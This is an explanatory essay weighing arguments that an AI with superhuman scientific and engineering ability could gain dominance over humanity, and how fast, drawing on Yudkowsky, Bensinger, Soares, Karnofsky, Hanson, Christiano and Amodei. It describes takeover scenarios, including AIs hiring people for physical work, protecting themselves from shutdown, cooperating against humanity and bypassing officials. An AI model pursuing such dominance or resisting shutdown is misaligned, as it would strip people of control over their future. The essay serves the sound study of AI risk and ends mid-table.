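# Why superhuman scientific and engineering ability could let an AI system gain dominance faster than humans gained it over other species

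## The argument in outline

Humans decide what happens to most other animals, largely because of technology. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that a machine far better than people at science and engineering could gain similar power over humanity. They argue that it could do so in years or less, whereas humans took many thousands of years.

### Where the idea came from

The worry that machines might take control is older than the computer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recounts in *Human Compatible* (2019) that Samuel Butler built part of an 1872 novel around it, and that Alan Turing had that novel in mind when he told a Manchester audience in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning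 the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Yudkowsky (2006), an AI theorist, linked ability to power in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, complaining that people who think intelligence is no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees". Later in 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online how far and how fast AIs could improve themselves.

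Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject much of its present vocabulary. It lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including technology research, hacking and social manipulation. Katja Grace summarises the list in *Superintelligence 8*, written for an online reading group on the book. Bostrom also compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The Oxford Martin School's notice of the book, *Superintelligence* (2014), repeats the comparison. Russell later named this the gorilla problem, the problem of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" among machines much more intelligent than they are. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), calls a closely related argument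 the "second species" argument, because humanity might end up as only the second most powerful species on Earth. Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasises science, arguing that much of what makes general intelligence powerful is simply that science is powerful.

The species comparison is memorable but less rigorous than it seems. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) breaks it into three claims: that humans dominate other animals primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities, that humans will lose control of the future if another "species" with better abilities appears, and that AI will be that species. The page also lists objections, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense, and that being better than every human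 at arithmetic gives a calculator no dominance over anyone.

The examples of elephants and calculators count against the idea that cleverness alone brings dominance. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that cleverness brings dominance through technology, since elephants make almost no technology and calculators make none. Another objection is harder to answer. Humans may dominate mainly because they can communicate and store what they learn, with individual ability mattering less. If so, a very clever machine resembles a very clever human only in individual ability, the less important factor in human dominance.

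### The five steps

With technology as the link, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans dominate other species mainly through technology.
2. In conflicts between groups of humans, modest technological gaps have often been decisive.
3. An AI could be far better than humans at producing technology.
4. It could produce technology, and put it to use, much faster than humans did.
5. So it could gain dominance sooner after acquiring the ability than humans did.

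Steps 1 to 3 concern whether an AI system could gain dominance, and steps 4 and 5 concern how quickly. Separating these questions is useful because many people accept that dominance is possible but doubt that it would come quickly.

Step 1 rests on the observation that humans defeated predators through invention, despite their poor claws and teeth. As Yudkowsky puts it, "We invented the battleground on which we defeated lions and wolves." Nobody watching early humans would have predicted armoured tanks. This would explain why no one can now name the invention with which an AI would win, but it also leaves a sceptic with nothing definite to check.

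Step 2 also affects how fast an AI could gain dominance, although it mentions no times. A technological gap is how far one side's tools and methods are ahead of the other's, measured where possible in years of progress. The gap between humans and lions is enormous, but wars among humans suggest that a smaller gap can be enough for dominance. The usual example is the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. If a smaller gap is enough, an AI has less to invent before it can gain dominance.

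Yudkowsky sorts people's pictures of a smarter-than-human AI into three families, all of which he considers unreliable. Some people imagine a human genius, who files patents and makes money on the stock market. Others imagine a civilisation from the future, which quickly invents whatever humans would have invented a century or a millennium from now. Still others imagine a new species, with powers that look like magic. In step 3, "far better" has to mean something like the future civilisation. Yudkowsky grants that if an AI like the human genius turned against people, it would be about as dangerous as a brilliant human enemy, though many such AIs would begin to look like a rival nation.

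Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects to the species comparison. Humans have symbolic language and technology that accumulates, while chimpanzees have neither. Vinding calls this "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". If that is right, the human rise over other animals is little evidence of what a further gain in ability would bring, and the argument has to rest almost entirely on steps 2 to 4.

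The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because humans gained dominance slowly. An AI system that took three centuries would easily satisfy step 5, and humanity would have that long to respond. Most of the interest and disagreement concerns the stronger claim that an AI system would take years or less. Evidence that it would be faster than humans were does not establish that claim.

### Terms

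One party dominates another if its aims prevail whenever the two parties' aims conflict. For example, when people and wild animals need the same land, people generally get it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines power in almost the same way, as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. Dominance does not require killing anyone. Gorillas still exist, but Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that they have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow".

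"Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for what Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, describes as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The level required depends on the state of the world. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might no longer be enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Several states, for example, could destroy much of the world with nuclear weapons, but none of them controls it.

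Great ability also does not guarantee a decisive advantage. Grace imagines an AI whose copies together outperform the rest of humanity. If different people control different copies, the copies do not act as one party, and no one holds a decisive advantage. Grace adds that new technologies usually turn out this way.

Bensinger's term "STEM-level AI" means an AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as capable human scientists (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). This excludes narrow systems such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo reasons impressively about sequences of board positions but about nothing else, whereas a STEM-level system has to reason about the physical world. Bensinger suspects that engineers could in principle build a narrow machine that matched human scientists in a single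 field, but expects them to find the general kind first. A STEM-level system might be no better than a good human scientist, which is not enough for step 3, but Bensinger also claims that it would surpass human scientists immediately or very soon.

A superintelligence is an AI that substantially surpasses humans at every kind of intellectual work, so an AI could reach superhuman engineering without being one. Bostrom's definition, which Fitch quotes in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*, is slightly more cautious and covers "virtually all domains of interest". Russell (2022) points out that machine abilities are very uneven (a search engine remembers well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program) and concludes that there will be no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". Steps 3 and 4 mention only technology, so they leave room for a system that is brilliant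 at science and engineering but mediocre at strategy or persuasion. Whether such a system could gain dominance is much less clear than whether a superintelligence could.

### Three clocks

People who argue about how fast all this might go are often timing different things. There are at least three clocks:

- the building clock, which measures the time until someone builds such an AI;
- the invention clock, which measures the time the AI then needs to invent decisive technology;
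- the deployment clock, which measures the time it needs to put that technology to use, in quantity and in the places where it counts.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive estimate how long it will take to build, not how quickly it would then gain dominance. These forecasts have a poor record. Bostrom remarked in 2014 that since the 1940s forecasters had tended to place human-level machines about twenty years ahead, so the expected date had receded by a year each year. Bensinger wrote in April 2023 that STEM-level AI could well be five or fifteen years off, but that agreement on the date was not crucial. The five steps do not depend on the date. Someone can expect the AI next spring or in 2100 and, in either case, believe that it would then take a year or a century to gain dominance.

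Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine", and on 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The speed of that reaction depended on neutrons, not on how fast the physicists had worked. Yudkowsky concludes that slow progress in building AI is no evidence that the AI will be slow once built. That seems right, but it does not show that experiments and manufacturing would be quick. Unlike a chain reaction, a machine inventing weapons or industrial processes might have to run experiments and wait for a factory.

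Different things can slow invention and deployment. Invention depends on thinking and, to a disputed extent, on experiment, while deployment depends on materials, machinery, energy and people's cooperation or acquiescence. The slowest necessary step limits the pace of each, so an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person gains little if thinking was not the slow step. Some deployment also has to happen during invention, as it did in the development of human technology, because inventors often need one new tool before they can design the next.

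The comparison in step 5 must measure how long humans and an AI each take to gain dominance once they have the necessary ability. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says the human and gorilla lineages split around ten million years ago, but much of the time since then went into producing the human brain. Comparing all ten million years with an AI's first year of work would greatly exaggerate the AI's relative speed. The human period should instead run from when humans had the ability to when they had dominance, though both dates are hard to establish.

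Self-improvement creates a similar timing problem on the AI side. Suppose a STEM-level system spends two years redesigning itself into a superintelligence and then invents a decisive technology in a month. The process takes a little over two years if timed from STEM level, but only a month if timed from superintelligence. A good part of the apparent disagreement about speed may come simply from choosing different starting points.

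### Ability and motive

The argument is about what an AI system with superhuman scientific and engineering ability could do if it existed, and it leaves open what the system would want to do. Yudkowsky uses the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out the premise that the superintelligence would choose to bake them. Likewise, the fact that an AI could overpower humanity doesn't imply that it will, without the further premise that it would choose to.

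Ngo's second species argument has four parts: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will consequently gain control of humanity's future. The five steps assume the first part, omit the two about goals, and explain how the last might happen. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo is most confident that people will build such AIs, next most confident that the AIs would gain control given the other three parts, and less confident in the two claims about goals. The claim about control also depends on conditions such as the speed of AI development and how well humans cooperate.

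Ability and motivation can't be completely separated in this argument. Ngo observes that humans owed their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence. An AI with superb engineering skill but no such drive might never gain dominance as humans did. But a government or company with firm control of a STEM-level AI could supply the drive itself, and the five steps would then describe what the AI's owners could do to everyone else.

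### Three positions

Writers such as Yudkowsky and Bensinger hold that scientific and engineering ability far beyond the human level would quickly bring a decisive advantage. Others dispute step 4. They accept that such an AI could invent remarkable things, but argue that experiments, factories and institutions would hold it much closer to the ordinary pace of industry. A third group doubts that ability turns into power by itself, however fast the inventions come. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), for example, remarks in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

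## The case for rapid dominance through science and engineering

The fullest case for rapid dominance comes from Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, who are all associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares and Yudkowsky also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). All three expect an AI that matches human scientists to surpass them almost at once. They also believe that developing decisive technology mainly requires more hard thinking, which a machine could do very fast. *The Problem*, MIRI's overview for general readers, compares the result to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. The modern army would win because of its technology, and MIRI expects an AI to gain a similar advantage over everyone else.

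### Why human scientists might fall behind

Bensinger's essay for MIRI starts from the fact that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), although natural selection never rewarded anyone for being good at either. The brain evolved to solve other problems, but the abilities that resulted happened to work for every science. Bensinger infers that ability in one science comes with ability in the others, so engineers who automate scientific ability will probably get all the sciences together. That would be more useful than having each science separately, because one insight can lead to dozens of others, sometimes in different fields.

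The same fact suggests that human brains are not especially well suited to science. The only direct preparation Bensinger mentions is on the level of telling four objects from five. An ability that natural selection never acted on is unlikely to be at its maximum, though people could be slightly or far below it.

Bensinger thinks human scientific ability is far below the limit of what is possible. People have very limited working memory and can barely multiply two modest numbers in their heads. A machine could in principle keep thousands of complicated mathematical structures in mind and notice connections among them, and some discoveries might occur only to a reasoner that could do this. Human reasoning is also full of biases and blind spots, and scientists have sometimes taken decades to make technically simple advances.

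Working memory is a better example than arithmetic, since any physicist can use a computer for arithmetic. A computer can also store a thousand structures for the physicist, but it can't make the physicist see how they fit together.

Narrow AI provides some evidence about how quickly machines pass people. In about a year, Go programs went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the strongest. MIRI adds that a later program, AlphaGo Zero, took three days to go from no knowledge of the game to surpassing every human player. Bensinger concedes that Go is not a representative example. Chess programs were entering amateur tournaments in the late 1960s but did not beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

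Go also suits machines unusually well, because a program can easily play millions of games against itself. Nobody can simulate the physical world in full detail, as Bensinger grants. A sudden jump is therefore most likely in fields where a machine can check its own work quickly, and mathematics has followed this pattern. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists several recent AI results. They include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. A sudden jump may be less likely in laboratory science, where checking an idea often takes an experiment.

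Engineers also escape some of the constraints on evolution. MIRI gives the example of the birth canal, which limited brain size because it could not widen much without making upright walking harder. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. They can also optimise a system directly for mathematics and engineering, and Bensinger expects a machine built for science to outperform the human brain, which did not evolve for it.

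Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it afterwards, so whoever trains a STEM-level AI can run a great many copies. Genewein and colleagues list further advantages that grow with computing power, including faster reading and writing, exact copies that keep everything the original has learned, and the pooling of experience among copies. They add that even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and mathematics would still limit it.

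Bensinger argues that any one of several such advantages would put machines well ahead. If so, someone who expects AI to reach the human level in science and stay there for years, while society adapts, has to expect every one of them to fail. "Any one" is probably too strong, because a system with perfect mental arithmetic but ordinary judgement would speed up only research limited by arithmetic. It is much harder to dispute the weaker claim that AI with all these advantages together is unlikely to stay at the human level. As Bensinger understands it, even Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for expecting a gradual transition, does not predict a long pause there, since the decades in Christiano's forecast come before AI matches human scientists.

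### Bensinger's timetable

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for an argument for AI catastrophe with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger answered with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). In it, Bensinger gives humanity little chance of surviving more than five years after STEM-level AI is invented, and thinks humanity could plausibly die out within a year or even three months.

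"Invention" here means the moment when a developer correctly recognises that it could build a working STEM-level system within a year, so the five years begin before the system exists. They also include time for the technology to reach developers who are less careful than the first. Bensinger expects that to take only months or years, noting that other groups needed far less than a decade to match GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

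The five years in the forecast are the time until human extinction. Extinction depends on an AI's aims as well as its abilities, so the forecast does not directly estimate the time to dominance.

Bensinger's narrower premise, about ability alone, is that within those five years some developers will be able to build an AI that could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it wanted one. Bensinger offers no calculation for either the five years or the three months, so both are best read as informed judgement. Bensinger also says the premise would fail if STEM-level AI were impossible, if there were no way to turn intelligence into control of the world, or if early systems were not intelligent enough to use one.

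Bensinger acknowledges that MIRI has never written a definitive account of why it expects STEM-level AI to be so powerful, and refers readers to a few shorter arguments. The most substantial is by Soares.

### Thinking as the bottleneck

Bensinger quotes Soares's comments on a report about AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Soares argues there that sufficiently deep and good thinking is very probably the scarce ingredient in a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, the world already has most of the materials, equipment and workers that decisive technology would require, but lacks someone who knows what to tell the workers to make.

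Soares supports the claim partly with biology. Living cells already contain machinery that assembles complicated molecular structures according to instructions. A mind that understood proteins well enough could start with that machinery instead of first creating a new industry. Soares therefore thinks that a lack of understanding is the only obstacle to very capable molecular machines.

An AI would not need a body or a factory of its own, since it could use an internet connection to earn money and hire people for physical work. Soares says that the laws of physics have turned out to be "full of exploitable hacks", such as electric light and nuclear fission. Someone who had never heard of fission would not guess how much energy a lump of uranium can release, and other effects just as large may still be undiscovered.

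An AI that hires people to do physical work is still limited by how fast they work. How much this delays the AI depends on how many rounds of work it needs. If a single round is enough, the delay might be a few weeks. If it needs five hundred week-long rounds, and has to see the result of each before planning the next, the work takes almost ten years no matter how quickly the AI thinks between rounds.

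Soares also claims, in the same passage, that understanding produces practical results suddenly. If someone has worked out only 90% of how a molecular machine will behave, the machine they build probably won't work at all, rather than having 90% of the effect. Soares similarly expects that 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time could achieve things that would be impossible with a million hours of six-year-olds' time. If so, an AI's practical achievements might give little warning, because a system just short of the necessary understanding would have achieved almost nothing.

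The 90% example also creates a difficulty for Soares. If a design that is 90% right fails, an AI's untested design must be almost entirely right to work. Engineers usually find the last 10% by building the thing and watching it fail. A sharp threshold makes the reward for understanding sudden, but it also makes that reward harder to reach by reasoning alone. Much then depends on how far reasoning can replace experiment.

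### Biology as proof of what is possible

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes algae as solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that copy themselves in less than a day. Algae, like all living cells, contain ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and assemble the matching proteins. Some of those proteins help to build things that are not made only of protein, such as bone. Essentially the same ribosomes, given different instructions, produce porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria. Living cells therefore show that physics allows microscopic factories that copy themselves.

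Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a lower bound on what is possible, because natural selection has limitations that engineers do not. One is that it is slow. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 3%, which is a lot for a mutation, still dies out 94% of the time. When one does spread to everyone in a population of 100,000, it takes 768 generations on average.

Natural selection also cannot redesign an organism from scratch. The nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the whole neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up, a path of about fifteen feet. The route was short in fish, and the nerve lengthened as necks did.

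Changes that are useful only in combination are even harder for evolution to produce. If a feature needs five genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one animal in 100,000 will have all five. An engineer can make all five changes at once. Human engineers have already outperformed biology in some areas, with aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast.

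All this is good evidence that molecular machines could be much better than those in living cells, but poor evidence about how soon anyone could build them. Birds had always shown that flight was possible, yet inventors still spent centuries trying to fly, as Yudkowsky and Soares mention. The physicist Richard Feynman reasoned similarly in 1959, when he calculated how small a device could hold all the books ever written and used DNA to show that his estimate was conservative. More than sixty years later, engineers have made great progress but still have not reached the density he described.

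Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence could build such machines. The difficulty seems to them to be mostly in the thinking, and they do not expect a long period of testing. They add that their book's argument does not depend on this guess.

### Ten thousand times human speed

How fast a machine could think is the one part of the case with a definite number. Yudkowsky and Soares explain where it comes from in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another supplement to the book. Transistors can switch on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose a machine needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. Counting only one billion operations a second, the machine still comes out 10,000 times faster:

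1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

At 10,000 times human speed, a year of thought would take about 53 minutes. The 400 years since the scientific revolution would take about 15 days, and the roughly 300,000 years that modern humans have existed would take about 30 years. Slower machines would take proportionally longer.

| Human thinking time | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
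|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37 days | 9 hours | 53 minutes |
| 400 years | 40 years | 5 months | 15 days |
| 300,000 years | 30,000 years | 300 years | 30 years |

MIRI says that people should expect a superintelligence to be at least like a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed and make about two hundred years of scientific progress every week. At that speed, the scientists would do about two hundred years of thinking a week, but sceptics dispute whether this would amount to two hundred years of progress.

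Yudkowsky and Soares mean that human-style thinking could in principle run this fast on existing hardware. They are not predicting how many operations it takes to simulate a neuron. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* objects to measuring mental speed by chip speed. The clock in an advanced AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, but no useful computation finishes in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, each use of the small memory closest to the processor takes about thirty ticks.

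Today's language models seem to work at far less than 10,000 times human speed. They work in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second from a model, which is about four times the human rate if a model's token represents as much thought as a person's. Some services are faster, but present systems are closer to the left-hand column of the table than to the right-hand one.

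Even an AI that thought 10,000 times faster would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they imagine a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on riding to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse reduces the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which makes the whole trip only two and a half times faster. No car, however fast, could make it more than three times faster. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

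1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As *s* grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), so the time spent on things other than thinking sets the limit.

Even a little unavoidable waiting would make the times in the table much longer. If 1% of the 400 years since the scientific revolution went into experiments and construction that nobody could have hurried, repeating that progress would take about four years instead of 15 days. If the share was 10%, it would take forty years. Nobody knows the true share, and an AI would not have to repeat the detours that human scientists took. But a very large number of scientists worked in parallel during those 400 years, so a small group that thinks for 400 years would not do the same amount of work.

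Yudkowsky and Soares reply that thinking can partly replace experiments or speed them up. A good enough reasoner may find the answer in old observations, or may run many rough tests at once instead of a single slow one. MIRI compares programmers, who test their work many times a day because testing takes little effort, with designers of space probes, who plan very carefully because they have few chances. A mind that thought thousands of times faster than a person would find every test slow, so it would plan as carefully as the probe designers do. It would also tend to choose very small machines, since experiments on small things finish sooner.

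The comparison with space probes shows that careful thought can reduce the need for tests, but space probes still take years to build, so it doesn't show that the work goes quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that the need for experiments is probably "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem" as a limit on speed. That doesn't settle whether decisive technology would take weeks or decades to develop.

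### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on the blog Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.

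The number follows from the difference between what it costs to train a system and what it costs to run one. Karnofsky adapted estimates from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a system that someone builds around 2036. Training it takes about 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic), and running one copy takes about 10^14 a second. If the owner then uses the same amount of computing power to run copies, the result is

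10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work.

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky writes that this is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The AIs could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computing power, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

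Karnofsky's argument is mostly that civilisation would be in serious trouble if a population with human skills and roughly humanity's size set out to overpower everyone else. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

The result depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using that central estimate while keeping his figure for training reduces the population to about 30 million. But he chose numbers that suit an early arrival, and he notes that Cotra's central assumptions as a whole would give an even larger population than his own.

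Beyond the arithmetic, Karnofsky assumes that a large population of AIs would find some way to protect itself from being switched off, and that the AIs would cooperate with one another. He thinks competition among companies and governments would offer no protection if all their AIs were willing to join forces. Grace's point that copies under different people's control do not act as one party applies most strongly here, because AIs that are no cleverer than people have only their numbers to rely on.

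In October 2025 Epoch AI made a similar estimate for real computers. It estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. If each token represented as much thinking as a token of human thought, that would equal the thinking of 80 million people in an eight-hour day. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch's figure of 7 million combines these two methods. An older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. All these estimates cover only the tasks that AI could already do, while Karnofsky's AIs can do any remote job.

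Epoch AI based its estimate on OpenAI having total computing power equal to 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. That had grown to the equivalent of 1.7 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

The number for the whole world is larger. According to Epoch AI, all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. The low figure is for requests that involve a lot of text, as long independent tasks do. Dividing that figure by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for a working day gives roughly 5 to 50 million workers. This estimate is very rough because Epoch's figures are for a different model, but it suggests a population well below Karnofsky's 300 million. Epoch expects capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the same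 chips and their successors would reach 300 million workers between 2027 and 2029.

Others expect faster growth or start from a larger number. *Counting AGIs* quotes the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines perhaps 100 million human-equivalents when human-level AI arrives, running at ten times human speed or more soon afterwards. Genewein and colleagues combine better chips, more spending and more efficient software to get growth of about ten times a year. In their thought experiment, described in i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, the first human-level AI is so expensive that the world can run only 1,000 copies, but five years later it can run 100 million.

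The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. However, Genewein and colleagues warn that more capable AIs may need much more computing power per copy, and that developers may use much of their computing power for research.

Having more AIs shortens research in a different way from having faster ones. A hundred million AIs of ordinary ability could follow up a hundred million ideas at once, which helps a great deal if the work divides easily, but much less if each step depends on the result of the last. Karnofsky writes that it is hard to say how quickly such a population could develop new technologies, though he thinks it could quite possibly amass huge resources quickly.

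## The case that experiments, industry and institutions would set the pace

Many people who expect AI to transform technology doubt that it could do so in weeks or months. Some of them accept that an AI could overpower humanity. They disagree with MIRI mainly about how much greater intelligence could speed up the slowest steps, such as growing a bacterial culture, which takes days however intelligent the experimenter is.

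### UberTool

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), by asking readers to imagine a venture capitalist reading a business plan from a company called UberTool Corp. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another. Tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. The company plans to repeat this loop in private, using each improved version to make the next, until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. It will then emerge from secrecy and more or less take over the world. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

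Loops like this exist, and Hanson thinks they contribute to ordinary economic growth. But the bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case to an UberTool that Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. It is hard to imagine a better start, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software in advance would have helped much, because an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and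 the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson argues that one project seldom outgrows the rest of the world, mainly because it has to find all the small insights itself, while everyone outside can learn from each other. A leading firm also buys from other firms, which share in its gains, and its ideas leak to competitors.

Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to it. An AI that improves AI design improves the designer, whereas a better mouse did not give Engelbart's engineers better brains. Engelbart also led only a small team, while tens of millions of AI copies could form a large community of builders and users by themselves. This answers Hanson fairly well for software, which the copies would use all day, but less well for physical machines, because the copies cannot learn from inside a data centre how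 an engine behaves in mud.

### Why weaker systems might transform the world first

Christiano argued for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). "Takeoff" usually means the transition from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

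Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that an AI slightly worse than the one MIRI worries about would have almost as much impact. Earlier systems would therefore have already transformed the world by the time anyone built that one. He thinks this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

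Christiano argues that whether an AI can gain dominance depends on the technological gap between it and the rest of the world at the time. He thinks that even a fairly crude general AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. But he expects such an AI to arrive in a world that already has others nearly as good, which would make dominance harder to gain than it seems today.

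Christiano considers the comparison of humans with chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but build nothing like human technology, so perhaps an AI slightly below some threshold would be almost useless too. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or the ability to make scientific progress. AI developers select for usefulness throughout development, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee should already be valuable.

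In the chat transcript Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky disputes the second step. He argues that a precursor can have nearly all of the technology of what follows it but almost none of the effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction, it fell just short of sustaining one. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have but less than 10% of the impact.

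Yudkowsky also uses the slowness of institutions to argue against Christiano. He argues that people can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Likewise, an AI that can drive a car can't put it on the road without official permission. Weaker systems might therefore leave the world mostly unchanged until one appeared that could bypass the officials.

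This seems to me the best reply to Christiano, and it applies to anyone who counts on slow institutions for protection.

Slow institutions would delay a powerful AI's inventions, but they also delay the weaker AI that is supposed to strengthen everyone else first. The longer armies and regulators take to adopt weaker AI, the further behind they will be when a powerful one arrives. That gap helps the powerful AI only if it can act without their permission.

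Gradual progress can still be quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who set out to study a slow takeoff. He predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

Christiano has never ruled out a sudden change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave it about one chance in three. In Patel's *Paul Christiano*, an interview of 16 November 2026, he gave about the same chance to superintelligence arriving within a year if development does not slow down. World output has not been growing at anything like 19% a year, the rate that would double it in four years. If superintelligence arrived within a year, a four-year doubling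 of output could still come before a one-year doubling, but only if factories and institutions held back its effect on the economy for several years.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes those constraints in more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that they would add very little.

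Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much extra intelligence adds, and lists five things that could run short when intelligence is plentiful. Not all of them would hold back an AI that was trying to gain dominance.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Would it slow an AI seeking dominance? |
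|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Yes, though much less in software |
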